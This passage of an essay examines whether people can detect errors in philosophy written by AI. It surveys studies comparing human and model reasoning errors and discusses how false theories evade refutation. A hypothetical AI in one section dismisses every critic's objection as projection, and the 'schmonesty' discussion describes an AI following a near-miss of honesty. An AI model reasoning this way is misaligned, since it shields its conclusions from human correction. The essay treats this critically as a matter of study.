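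The half of the errors that the method could not rebuild matters most for the question of unfamiliar errors. The method only searches for programs that differ from the correct one by a few lines, and an error that came from a way of reasoning people don't have might well need a very different program. It also replaces lines without adding any, so it tends to miss rules that are more complicated than the right one. The study can therefore show that models make familiar errors at somewhat different rates from people, but it is much weaker evidence that they seldom make unfamiliar ones.

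### Traps set for people

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same reasoning errors as people. They used a theory that people hold several possibilities in mind and, when they learn something new, keep whichever fits it best. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. The king matches the first possibility, so people drop the second, even though Sally could have a king in that case too.

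A program generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. The researchers worded them as questions about alchemy, newly discovered planets and other unlikely subjects, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to 38 models. They then measured the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. This share tended to be larger for models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard. The Spearman correlation was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, as it often does with people.

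So the errors of better models may be more like human ones, which would be reassuring. But the trend is modest, and Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend when they counted fallacies as a share of all answers. Surprisingly, the better models also did not give more correct answers on these problems. This may not hold for current models, since the strongest ones tested were from the generation of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study also compared the models with a theory of human reasoning rather than with people who answered the same 383 problems.

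The larger difficulty is that every problem contained a trap designed for people, so the problems had little chance of exposing weaknesses peculiar to a model. If a model did make a peculiar error, the researchers grouped it with ordinary slips as an error that did not match the theory.

People and models make more similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with a missing word and two options for filling it in. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". Seemingly irrelevant details made a large difference. When the scene was about coffee, 79% of people gave the intended answer, but when it was about stew, fewer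 than 1% did. In another scene, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and both people and models got this right more often than when the scene was about a painting.

Studdiford and Lupyan divided the scenes into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, people's accuracy and the performance of the model Gemma-4-12B had a correlation of 0.89. Gemma-4-12B fitted people best, so this figure overstates how closely models in general match people, although the other models had similar patterns. In a further set of scenes that differed only in the object mentioned, the correlation was 0.40. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

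Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off the model components most sensitive to irrelevant content, such as whether a scene contained a painting or a mountain, and the models' resemblance to people dropped sharply. Switching off components that tracked an abstract relation, such as "north of", had much less effect. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The experiment is direct evidence of this for models, but the evidence for people is mainly that their answers are similar to the models' answers, which different processes can also produce.

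The format of the questions also limits what the study could discover. Each question has two options, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. A person may say that the stew gets warmer because Ali is presumably cooking it, and a model may say so for a reason that no person would think of, but the study would record the same answer for both. It can show that people and models get the same questions wrong, but it could not detect a new kind of error. The more than 99% of people who choose "warmer" may not even be making a mistake, since a storyteller who mentions a stove usually means it to matter.

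### Failing on different questions

The most accurate models in that study matched people's responses less closely because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 gave the intended answer 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people. This result is compatible with Richardson and colleagues' finding, because a model can make few mistakes, on questions that people find easy, and still make them in a recognisably human way.

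LeGris and colleagues found that their classifiers could hardly distinguish the better models' errors from people's. But how hard a puzzle was for people correlated only loosely with how hard it was for models (0.30 to 0.34). Puzzle difficulty was considerably more similar from one model to another.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests people and models on questions that ought to be easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Models tended to do worst where people did best, with a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 subcategories. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models were comparatively poor at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

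The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates this reversal. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. A picture of a few overlapping keys might be enough to make a model fail, but the writers may have had to make a logic question long or tricky before any model failed, which would make it harder for people too. The human scores also cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model scores cover only the 136 that survived later checks. Kelly and colleagues treat only the order of the categories as comparable.

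Whatever the correlation is, errors such as miscounting a row of mugs are striking because few people would make them and almost anyone can see them. They are also uncommon. On a single attempt, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, correctly answered 97.8% of questions chosen to provoke them.

Misperceived images caused about 73% of the wrong answers, but philosophy seldom depends on interpreting images. In about 8% of the errors, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after the writer had changed an important detail. These errors are more relevant to philosophy. Philosophers often alter one detail of a famous thought experiment to see whether the verdict changes, and a model that tends to solve the familiar version would give the verdict on the original. People make such errors too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four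 people who answered it named a real treaty.

Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds in philosophy. If it does, the difficult inferences may be the most reliable part of an AI's argument, and the mistake may be in a description of an example that a reviewer skimmed because it looked too simple to get wrong.

### What the jurors noticed

Most of these comparisons score only the final answer. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) also had experts read the explanations. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students receive a small sample of a language they have probably never seen, work out its rules and explain them. In 2026, members of the official jury graded AI solutions to the five new individual problems, using the same criteria as for students and without knowing which model had written each solution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, enough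 for a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants.

Even so, the jurors noticed several differences from the solutions they usually grade. For example, a model could contradict itself within a single problem. In a problem on colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini 3.6 Flash at first wrongly claimed that the names of objects came from doubling colour words. When asked directly in a later part how the colour words are formed, it gave the correct account. However, the researchers had asked for a separate explanation for each part, so the model had less reason than a student to keep its answers consistent.

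The models also missed the sort of broad patterns that students sometimes find. In a problem on the verbs of Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, no model identified the element "-a-", which appears in sentences about the less recent past. Other explanations were needlessly convoluted. Gemini divided some Komnzo verbs in the wrong place and then added a pronunciation rule to make the pieces fit. This overcomplication is the opposite of the oversimplifying in the ARC puzzles, but LeGris and colleagues' method would tend to miss it because the method cannot add lines to the correct program.

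The jurors' remarks are impressions rather than counts, and cover a handful of AI systems and only five problems. The models and students also had similar difficulties, with a correlation of 0.57 between how hard each group found the points in the marking scheme. But this study is the closest of these to reading a philosophy, because the jurors could notice odd reasoning as well as wrong answers. A philosophy is supposed to explain many cases with a few principles. If an AI explains each case separately, a reader who takes one chapter at a time may find every chapter convincing and never notice that two of them conflict.

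The jurors also saw that the strongest models used technical terms from linguistics, such as "iambic feet", but sometimes inconsistently or without completing the analysis. An expert with a marking scheme gives no credit for that, but other readers, including readers of philosophy, may take the vocabulary as a sign that the author has understood the problem.

### When two errors are of the same kind

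Whether an AI's error counts as a new kind of error depends partly on how finely one categorises errors. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort a sample of about 7,000 failures from 83 models into 17 categories. These include computation errors, factual errors and incomplete reasoning, which are all familiar human mistakes. But the language model created the categories by grouping short descriptions of errors under increasingly broad headings, and a broad category with a familiar name can include very unfamiliar errors.

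Carlsmith's "schmonesty" is a near-match for honesty. Mistaking it for honesty would fit ErrorAtlas's category for misidentified concepts. In LeGris and colleagues' scheme, the mistake would count as applying the right operation to the wrong feature, the most common human error, which made up 45.2% of the errors they could reconstruct on one half of the puzzles. Both labels would be accurate, but they would make an unfamiliar mistake look like an ordinary one.

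Very narrow categories have the opposite fault, since almost every error is new if described in enough detail. An error that fits no category is not necessarily alien, either. LeGris and colleagues could not classify 22.3% of the human errors they had reconstructed, because the rules behind them had no recognisable relation to the correct one. Among the models, less accurate set-ups produced more of these unclassifiable errors, so the results do not suggest that reasoning becomes stranger as models improve.

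It might be more useful to ask whether someone who knows the human version of a mistake can predict what the model will do next. If a person and a model both choose the rightmost shape, they will give the same answer to the next puzzle, but an AI that follows schmonesty will eventually act differently from a person who follows honesty.

### Errors that no answer key covers

All of these comparisons depend on knowing the right answer. The ARC puzzles had a correct grid, the olympiad had an official solution, and the card problems had a program that could check what follows from the premises. A model's answer counts as an error only if it differs from the expected one, so a false belief shared by the researchers and the model would be marked correct. None of the studies could therefore reveal an error that people cannot see.

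The expected answer can also be wrong or too narrow. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had another AI re-examine the answers marked wrong, and it classified about 3% of them as possibly correct or at least defensible. This is a small problem for questions about mugs, but philosophical questions have no agreed answer to begin with.

The ARC study includes a simple case of the hidden error. In 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues reconstructed, the rule fitted every example but gave the wrong result for the new grid. The share ranged from 3.0% to 6.7% for the models, on a smaller set of puzzles. Someone who has only the examples cannot fault such a rule, just as nobody can fault "all emeralds are grue" before time t. The researchers count it as wrong because the puzzle's designer had a different rule in mind, but they concede that it is arguably just as valid.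 A philosophy has to fit the cases people have already judged, but there is no designer to say which of the theories that fit them is right.

Although it is reasonable to start by assuming that the errors people can't check are mostly of familiar kinds if the checkable ones are, there are reasons to expect a difference. Many of the errors in the ARC puzzles seem to come from stopping the search too early, and GPT-OSS-120B made fewer and less crude errors when it reasoned for longer, but more reasoning would not correct a slightly wrong concept. Training also corrects many wrong concepts in checkable subjects, so the mistakes that remain there may be a poor guide to those in philosophy.

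These studies measured how often models are wrong, but the danger in philosophy also depends on how often people would fail to notice. None of them showed people an AI's mistaken rule and the examples it fits, without the correct answer, and recorded how often they accepted the rule. Researchers could get closer to measuring undetected errors that way.

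## How a false philosophy can survive every objection

A wrong rule for a grid puzzle usually fails on some later grid, and the solver then gives it up. A false philosophy can last for centuries without facing a comparable test. Sometimes this is because nobody has checked it, as when an argument is too long for anyone to read. The harder cases are philosophies that able critics have studied closely and still cannot refute. At least five things can protect such a philosophy, and several may do so at once. None of them requires dishonesty.

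### Claims that fit whatever happens

The idea that the universe began five minutes ago comes from Bertrand Russell, who used it in 1921 to show that remembering an event does not logically require the event to have happened. Russell did not believe it, but the naturalist Philip Gosse had believed something similar. In his 1857 book *Omphalos* (Greek for "navel"), Gosse argued that God gave Adam a navel even though Adam had no mother, and in the same way made the earth with signs of a past that never took place. Gosse could therefore accept any fossil that geologists found.

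On its own, though, the claim that God made the world with signs of a false past would fit a world full of dragon fossils equally well. To explain the fossils that geologists find, Gosse had to add that the false past looks just as a real one would. His followers therefore have to rely on geology to predict what lies in the next layer of rock.

In *Here be Dragons*, a doctoral thesis on pseudoscience, Boudry (2011) finds a similar manoeuvre among people who argue that an intelligent designer made living things. Some organs are useless or badly arranged in ways that make sense only as leftovers of evolution. Defenders of design can invent a separate purpose for each organ, or say that the designer wanted life to look as if it had evolved.

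A claim can also start out definite and become vague when challenged. Sigmund Freud traced every neurosis to repressed libido, clearly meaning sexual desire. As Boudry recounts, the neuroses of soldiers in the First World War did not fit this theory, and Freud kept it only by stretching "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love. Philosophers can do this without noticing. "All action is selfish" is a bold claim if it means that people never knowingly sacrifice their own interests, but it is nearly empty if it means that they do what they in some sense want to do. Someone can assert the bold claim, retreat to the empty one when a critic objects, and then return to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey", after the castle tower to which defenders withdrew when they could not hold the land around it.

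### Blaming some other assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a physical theory by itself. To derive a prediction O from a theory T, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions A, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the reasoning is:

If T and A are both true, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, T and A are not both true.

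Logic alone does not determine which of the two is false. Quine went further in 1951 and held that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Astronomers have blamed an auxiliary assumption both rightly and wrongly. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

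*The Stability Of Beliefs* (Polanyi, 1952) gives an example from chemistry. From the 1890s, H. B. Baker reported that thoroughly dried chemicals stopped reacting with each other. Some samples took up to three years to dry, so when other chemists failed to get the same result, it was reasonable to conclude that they had not dried theirs enough. Baker kept publishing such results for more than thirty years. Nobody ever disproved them, but chemists lost interest because the effect no longer fitted their understanding of how reactions work.

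Polanyi's main example is the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of central Africa whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. A Zande with a question addresses a poison called benge in the proper words, gives it to a fowl, and takes the answer from what happens to the fowl. Sometimes the oracle answers yes and then immediately answers no to the same question. Evans-Pritchard listed eight ways Azande could explain this, including that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that the owners of the forest had spoiled the plant in anger. He also asked what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without addressing the poison first. Azande thought this a waste of good poison, and if the fowl died, they would say that the poison could not have been good benge.

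These explanations are sensible for anyone who already trusts the oracle, but each should reduce that trust a little. Suppose one batch of poison in ten is bad. One failure is then easy to excuse, but excusing failures with three separate batches requires all three to be bad, which has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. A believer who explains the failures one at a time never multiplies these probabilities.

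### Explaining the critics

In 1919, Karl Popper, later a leading philosopher of science, was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work in Vienna. Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from its imitations, Popper (1957) recalls telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler explained the case easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed this experience now included the new case too.

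Admirers of Adler, Freud and Marx could also explain why other people were unconvinced, by saying that the doubters had a class interest in rejecting the theory or had repressions that needed treatment. Freud himself argued, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that everyone who judges psychoanalysis has repressed wishes, and that these produce a resistance disguised as intellectual disagreement.

Boudry, in a chapter based on work with Johan Braeckman, calls a defence like Freud's an "epistemic defense mechanism" because it is part of the theory. If Freud was right about the mind, his critics really would resist in this way. An "immunizing strategy" is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory. Astrologers, for example, have found that vague forecasts are safer, though nothing in astrology requires forecasts to be vague. A critic may be able to shame an astrologer into being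 more precise, but it is much harder to shame a Freudian, who answers critics by sincerely applying what he believes.

In an extreme case, every possible response from a critic counts in the theory's favour. Polanyi cites Zbigniew Stypułkowski, a leader of the Polish underground whom the Soviet authorities accused along with eleven other Poles. Only he refused to confess. His accusers took his refusal as a sign that the other confessions were genuine, which made the case against him stronger than if he had confessed too.

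An AI's philosophy could easily include a defence like Freud's. If an AI concludes that human intuitions about some subject are unreliable, it can use that conclusion to explain why people reject its views on the subject, and the explanation might even be correct.

### Coherent but cut off from the facts

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The best-known difficulty is the isolation objection, that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any connection to the world. Moritz Schlick complained in 1934 that anyone who relies on coherence alone must consider a consistent fairy tale as good as a work of history.

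A family history might say that Karl emigrated in 1890 and his brother Otto stayed to run the mill, with all its dates and letters consistent with each other. Swapping the two names throughout would produce an equally coherent history, but at most one of the two can be true, so we can't use coherence to choose between them.

People inside such a system may find it hard to notice the problem. Polanyi compares this to looking up words in a dictionary. Someone who doubts that a word means anything finds it defined by other words, which they don't doubt at that moment. They could check every word this way without looking at anything outside the dictionary.

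Coherentists can reply that perception forces new beliefs on people, and that an invented system will eventually clash with some of them. This is a good reply about family histories, because someone may find the passenger list of Karl's ship. In philosophy, the beliefs forced on people are mostly intuitions about cases, and the method of reflective equilibrium allows a thinker to give up an intuition that conflicts with a principle. A thinker who did this too readily could end up with a perfectly coherent philosophy by discarding every intuition that conflicted with it.

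Coherence is still some evidence of truth when the beliefs have independent origins. If two strangers describe the same accident in the same way, they are probably right. But an AI may have derived all the claims in its philosophy from the same few assumptions, in which case their agreement gives little reason to believe them.

### Intuitions that only one side has

An argument can persuade people only if it starts from something they accept. If a philosophy rests on an intuition that its opponents lack, its followers can only describe that intuition to them, and the opponents can give no reason that the followers would find stronger than the intuition.

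Arthur Schopenhauer looked inward, found that he was ultimately will, and concluded that the world in itself is will. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper notes that some existentialists later looked inward, found boredom, and concluded that the world in itself is nothingness. Popper rejects both conclusions, but his main response to the existentialists is that they speak of the world as a blind man might speak of a painter's colours. So he too is relying on something he thinks he can see and they cannot.

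Religious belief can have the same structure. As Boudry explains in *The Relentless Retreat* (2015), the philosopher Kelly James Clark thinks faith is like the belief that other people have minds, which people intuit rather than infer from evidence. On this view, a critic who asks for evidence has misunderstood what kind of belief faith is.

Sometimes one side sees something that the other cannot. A colour-blind person who doubts that red and green differ can test it. The doubter numbers some red and green balls on the underside, records which are which using a light meter, and shuffles them. If strangers with normal sight keep sorting the balls correctly without seeing the numbers, they must be detecting something. Nobody knows how to test Schopenhauer's claim that the world is will in this way, because no instrument can measure whether it is true.

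### A small system and three objections

A few beliefs are enough to form a self-protecting system. Suppose an AI believes that only creatures with language can have interests, because having an interest means being able to state, at least to oneself, what one wants. It also believes, correctly, that people project feelings onto anything that behaves a little like a person, even a robot vacuum cleaner. Finally, it believes that projection is strongest when people are emotionally involved, so it treats a strong conviction that an animal is suffering as a reason to suspect projection.

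A critic describes a dog that burned its paw, howled, and avoided the stove for weeks. The AI replies that a simple machine could also sound an alarm when damaged and avoid the place where it happened. It accepts that the dog's behaviour is real but says the critic has projected the suffering onto the dog.

The critic then cites a deaf man who learned no language until he was an adult and who remembers being in pain as a child. This is a better objection, since it relies on the man's own testimony. The AI replies that he is describing his childhood with concepts he acquired later, and so is projecting feelings onto his own past.

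Finally, the critic says that the AI would have given the same sort of answer whatever the evidence was, and that almost everyone who understands its theory finds it monstrous. The AI agrees that they find it monstrous, but says we should expect a theory that exposes a universal illusion to horrify nearly everyone.

None of these replies contains a logical blunder. Each relies on a belief that the critic is not questioning at that moment, which Polanyi calls circularity. He observes that defeating objections one by one also strengthens the system, and here the AI ends the conversation with three new examples of projection. Polanyi adds that this makes it harder for a better theory to develop, which he calls "suppressed nucleation", after the first stage of crystal growth. The idea that feeling comes before language needs many cases to seem plausible, and the AI explains away each case before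 the next one arrives.

The system is also easier to defend than the poison oracle. The Azande must assume a separate piece of bad luck to explain each failure, and those improbabilities multiply. The AI only has to assume an exaggerated view of projection once, and can then reuse it against any number of objections.

### The price of fitting everything

Popper came to see it as a weakness of Freud's and Adler's theories that they could explain any behaviour, though his friends thought this a great strength. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, turning his impulses to a higher purpose. An Adlerian can say that both felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other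 that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought that a good scientific theory rules things out, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

Probability shows what the weakness costs. Suppose that an experiment has ten possible outcomes, and that one theory is compatible with all of them and favours none. It gives each outcome a probability of 0.1. A rival theory gives one particular outcome a probability of 0.8, and that outcome occurs. The odds then shift towards the rival by a factor of

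0.8 / 0.1 = 8

After three such experiments, the factor is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Someone who first thought the flexible theory a hundred times more probable than its rival should now think the rival about five times more probable, even though nothing has refuted the flexible theory.

This gain required a risk, because the rival left a probability of only 0.2 for the other nine outcomes, or about 0.022 each if divided equally. If one of those had occurred, the odds would have shifted towards the flexible theory by a factor of 4.5. Followers of the flexible theory may feel that they explained the actual outcome just as well as the rival did, because it is easy to explain an outcome after it happens. But the calculation uses the probability they would have given it beforehand.

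Popper would have rejected this version of his argument. He thought that every theory has a probability of zero, and that people should instead compare how well theories have survived severe tests. But on either account, a theory that could have fit any result gains little from fitting the actual one.

### Philosophies that make no predictions

The flexible theory lost because it gave the outcome a lower probability than its rival did. Many philosophies cannot lose this way. Popper discusses the thesis "the world is my dream". Anyone who accepts it expects to see the same tables and eclipses as everyone else, so each observation has the same probability whether or not the world is a dream. The factor is exactly 1, even after a million observations. Gosse protected his theory in the same way, by copying the geologists' predictions.

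Other philosophical claims assert only that something exists. Immanuel Kant held that someone who knew enough about a person's mind and circumstances could predict that person's actions as surely as an eclipse. As Popper notes, this amounts to saying that there exists a description of the person detailed enough to make the prediction, and failing to find one doesn't refute that. Likewise, no number of failed attempts could refute the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases when pronounced correctly.

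One might treat intuitions about cases as the observations. Suppose a moral theory permits an act that nearly everyone feels is wrong. A critic thinks people would have this feeling with probability 0.9 if the act were wrong and 0.1 if it were not, so the feeling counts against the theory by a factor of nine. A defender thinks people would have the feeling either way, perhaps because of how they were brought up, and gets a factor of one. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but it only makes their disagreement about whether to trust the intuition more precise.

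The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that neither a well-made eye nor a useless organ is evidence for or against a designer of living things unless people have independent grounds for saying what the designer would want. Boudry thinks this requirement is too strict. He says defenders of design may propose aims for the designer as long as a few aims cover many observations, and that declining to try counts against them. This seems fair when people offer a designer to explain what biologists observe. It helps much less with a theory of which creatures have interests, because nobody offers such a theory to explain observations. Any case against it has to rest on something else, such as how simple the theory is or which other beliefs people would have to give up to accept it.

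### Faults without names

Perhaps critics fail to refute bad philosophies because they lack words for what is wrong with them. The Australian philosopher David Stove defended a version of this view in *What is Wrong with Our Thoughts?* (1991), which quotes passages from Plotinus, Hegel and Foucault. Stove finds it obvious that each passage goes badly wrong in a different way, but he can't say how, and he thinks that nobody else can either. He wants a classification of errors in thought like medicine's classification of diseases, or nosology.

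Stove lists forty statements, most of them about the number three. The first, that there were three US presidents named Johnson between 1960 and 1970, is false. The second contradicts itself. Stove claims that nobody can name the fault in any of the other thirty-eight. One is that three comes between two and four only because God specifically wills it. Another is the question of how a person can be absolutely sure of not being the number three.

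Stove thinks that logic seldom helps because it deals with the relations between statements, while the trouble in these cases is within the statements themselves. The logical positivists, a pro-science school of the twentieth century, dismissed many such statements as meaningless. Stove replies that people have to understand a statement before they can see that something is wrong with it.

He suspects that a complete list of faults would be too long to use. After thirty-five years of marking student essays, he felt he could write a book about the mistakes in one typical sentence and a different book about the next. But he allows that chemistry once looked just as hopeless, until chemists reduced an apparently endless variety of substances to a table of elements. *What Is Wrong With Our Thoughts*, a post about his essay on an online forum, is more pessimistic. It rejects the idea that a small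 set of errors corrupts otherwise healthy thinking, because there are far more possible crazy thoughts than sane ones. If that is right, checking a philosophy against a list of known fallacies cannot show that it is sound, especially when it comes from a new kind of reasoner whose mistakes nobody has collected.

Stove's own admissions give some force to the reply that an error nobody can state may not be an error. He concedes that he cannot prove that any two of his forty faults are different. He also concedes that philosophers have actually believed some of the statements on his list. "There is no number three" is on it, and some able philosophers of mathematics defend that statement today because they deny that numbers exist. Stove relies on his readers to share his sense that such statements are hopeless. He and a reader who doesn't share it are at the same standstill as Popper and the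 existentialists.

History has examples of seemingly absurd conclusions that were true and of others that were false. Galileo noticed that every whole number has exactly one square, which suggests that there are as many squares as whole numbers, even though most whole numbers are not squares. This seemed absurd to him, and he concluded that "equal" and "greater" do not apply to infinite quantities. Mathematicians now accept that the two collections are the same size. Zeno argued in the fifth century BC that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because he must always first reach the place where the tortoise was. People knew this was wrong more than two thousand years before mathematicians had a precise theory of infinite sums to answer it.

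Zeno's paradox shows that an argument can contain an error long before anyone can say what it is. People could reasonably be confident that Achilles would pass the tortoise because they had seen fast runners overtake slow ones. But Galileo had only a feeling that something was absurd, and a reader who is uneasy about an AI's theory of value may have no more than that. Such unease is a good reason to keep looking for a fault, though only weak evidence that there is one.

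Stove himself named one fault that had lacked a name. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* recounts his description of a kind of argument that begins with a tautology, such as that we can think of things only under the forms of our own thought, and concludes that our thought cannot reach the truth. The premise means only that we think as we think, so nothing about truth follows from it. Once someone has pointed out this pattern, it is easy to recognise in other authors.

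### True theories can be hard to refute too

A philosophy that can answer every objection may still be true, so these examples don't justify treating every such philosophy as probably false. Popper considered both determinism and its denial, indeterminism, to be irrefutable. One of them must be true, so irrefutability cannot show that a theory is false. When he called irrefutability a vice, he meant that it made a theory unscientific, and he accepted that an unscientific theory might be true.

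Scientists also protect good theories from results that contradict them. In the 1880s, Svante Arrhenius proposed that salts split into electrically charged particles when they dissolve in water. Many chemists thought this absurd, because sodium reacts violently with water. They soon accepted the idea, but his law for how much of a substance splits worked for weak solutions like vinegar and failed completely for common salt. According to Polanyi, textbooks printed these failures for more than thirty years and called them "anomalies". Chemists finally replaced the law with one that took account of the electrical forces between the particles. Arrhenius was still right that salt splits, so chemists who had dropped his whole theory at the first bad measurement would have rejected a true idea.

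Explaining critics away can sometimes be correct. After some strokes, patients sincerely deny that their arm is paralysed, and doctors regard the denial as a symptom. This looks much like Freud's treatment of his opponents, but the doctor can test for paralysis by asking the patient to lift the arm.

A theory's history of repairs can count against it if the repairs do nothing except prevent its refutation. Boudry takes this idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who accepted that every scientific theory has a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions but expected changes to the belt to lead to something new. Le Verrier's proposal of an extra planet gave astronomers a place to point their telescopes. Explaining an oracle's failure by saying "the poison was bad" leads to no discovery if the failure is the only sign of bad poison.

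Polanyi doubted that any neutral rule could separate the good uses of these defences from the bad ones. He thought that scientists and Azande ignore inconvenient facts in much the same way, and could say only that he believed scientists were more often right to do so. This concedes too much, since chemists can make new compounds and astronomers can find new planets, and those successes do not depend on who is judging. But a philosophy that makes no predictions has no such successes. If its followers could have answered any objection whether or not the philosophy was true, its survival is not evidence for or against it.

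## Judging a philosophy false without refuting it

A pupil can reject a proof that 2 = 1 before finding the division by zero in it, and philosophers have several ways to reject an entire philosophy before finding its error. All of them require something the reader trusts more than the argument, so they fail when the reader has nothing like that to rely on.

### Moore's hands

In a 1939 lecture, the philosopher G. E. Moore set out to prove that things exist outside our minds. As the philosopher William Lycan recounts, Moore held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and added that hands are external to our minds. He called this a "perfectly rigorous" proof. The proof looks like a joke, because a sceptic who thinks we may all be dreaming will doubt the hands too.

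Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 paper, takes Moore more seriously. He suggests that Moore was really playing defence. It is then up to the sceptic to provide an argument, such as:

If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not dreaming.
I do not know that I am not dreaming.
Therefore, I do not know that I have hands.

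Moore can reply that he does know he has hands, so one of the premises must be false. His reasoning is as valid as the sceptic's, so which argument to accept depends on whether one is surer of having hands or of the sceptic's two general claims about knowledge. Moore was surer that he had hands. The philosopher David Lewis called such things "Moorean facts", which we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against them.

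The reply has a simple form in probabilities. Suppose that a valid argument has three premises and that a reader is 99% sure its conclusion is false. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is too, so

P(first is false) + P(second is false) + P(third is false) ≥ 0.99

At least one premise must therefore have a 33% chance or more of being false, however obvious it looks, though the reader does not have to know which. But if the argument is a treatise with 300 premises, the reader could doubt each one by only a third of one percent and still be almost certain that the treatise is wrong, without finding any single premise doubtful enough to object to.

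Kelly admits that it is hard to say how this differs from dogmatism. His best answer is that a reader may fail to find a flaw in an argument either because it has none or because the reader isn't knowledgeable or clever enough to see it. Choosing the second explanation is rather modest. The sceptic distrusts appearances everywhere else, yet insists that an argument which appears flawless really is. The second explanation is even more likely when the argument comes from an AI whose errors people cannot see.

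Kelly thinks the sceptic's argument could never reasonably persuade us. Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails. Their dispute stems from an old puzzle, the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion to pick out which beliefs are knowledge, but we need examples of knowledge to test a criterion. Moore starts from the examples, without first settling on a criterion.

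### When common sense loses

Many of Moore's followers allow that science can overturn common sense but deny that philosophy can. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that this position is unstable. People ordinarily assume that if a piano recital and a baseball game happened at the same time, they did so absolutely. According to special relativity, they may be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, and no frame is the correct one. A rival theory, neo-Lorentzianism, preserves the common-sense belief by holding that one frame is correct. Both theories predict the same observations, so no experiment can decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and Rinard points out that the preference for simpler theories is a philosophical principle. If that principle can defeat a common-sense belief, a purely philosophical argument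 with equally strong premises could do so too.

Rinard anticipates the reply that people were never as sure about simultaneity as they are about their hands. That seems right, but it implies that common sense is not specially protected from argument. People can reasonably keep a belief despite an argument against it only as far as they have good reason to be sure of it. They have good reason to be sure that they have hands, and that a dog that has burned its paw is in pain. Moore's reply is weaker when an AI tells people what they owe to a million copies of one mind, because they have much less reason to be sure of their own beliefs about that.

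### Consequences and self-application

A critic can sometimes judge a strange doctrine by working out what it implies about a familiar case. The view that only creatures with language have interests is hard to judge when applied to a future machine, but it also implies that a newborn baby has no interest in avoiding pain. Anyone who is sure that this is false can reject the view, including its application to machines.

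Defenders of a philosophy with a consequence that seems absurd usually either accept the consequence or reinterpret it. Peter Unger accepted it when he argued that nobody knows anything at all. Peter van Inwagen reinterprets it. He argues that there are no tables, but adds that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table, and that these are enough for eating dinner. A critic can then no longer cite the dinner table as evidence against him.

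A critic can apply a philosophy to itself without relying on a shared intuition about babies or tables, because the test uses the philosophy's own standard. Someone who says that every claim merely expresses the speaker's class interest has to explain why this claim is an exception. The same test works against an AI that dismisses human intuitions about a subject as unreliable. If the AI learned about the subject from human writing, its own premises may rest on those intuitions.

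A philosophy that fails its own test needs changing somewhere, but the failure doesn't show where. Passing is little evidence that it is true, because a book of consistent falsehoods would also pass if it included the sentence "Everything in this book is true".

### How logical positivism ended

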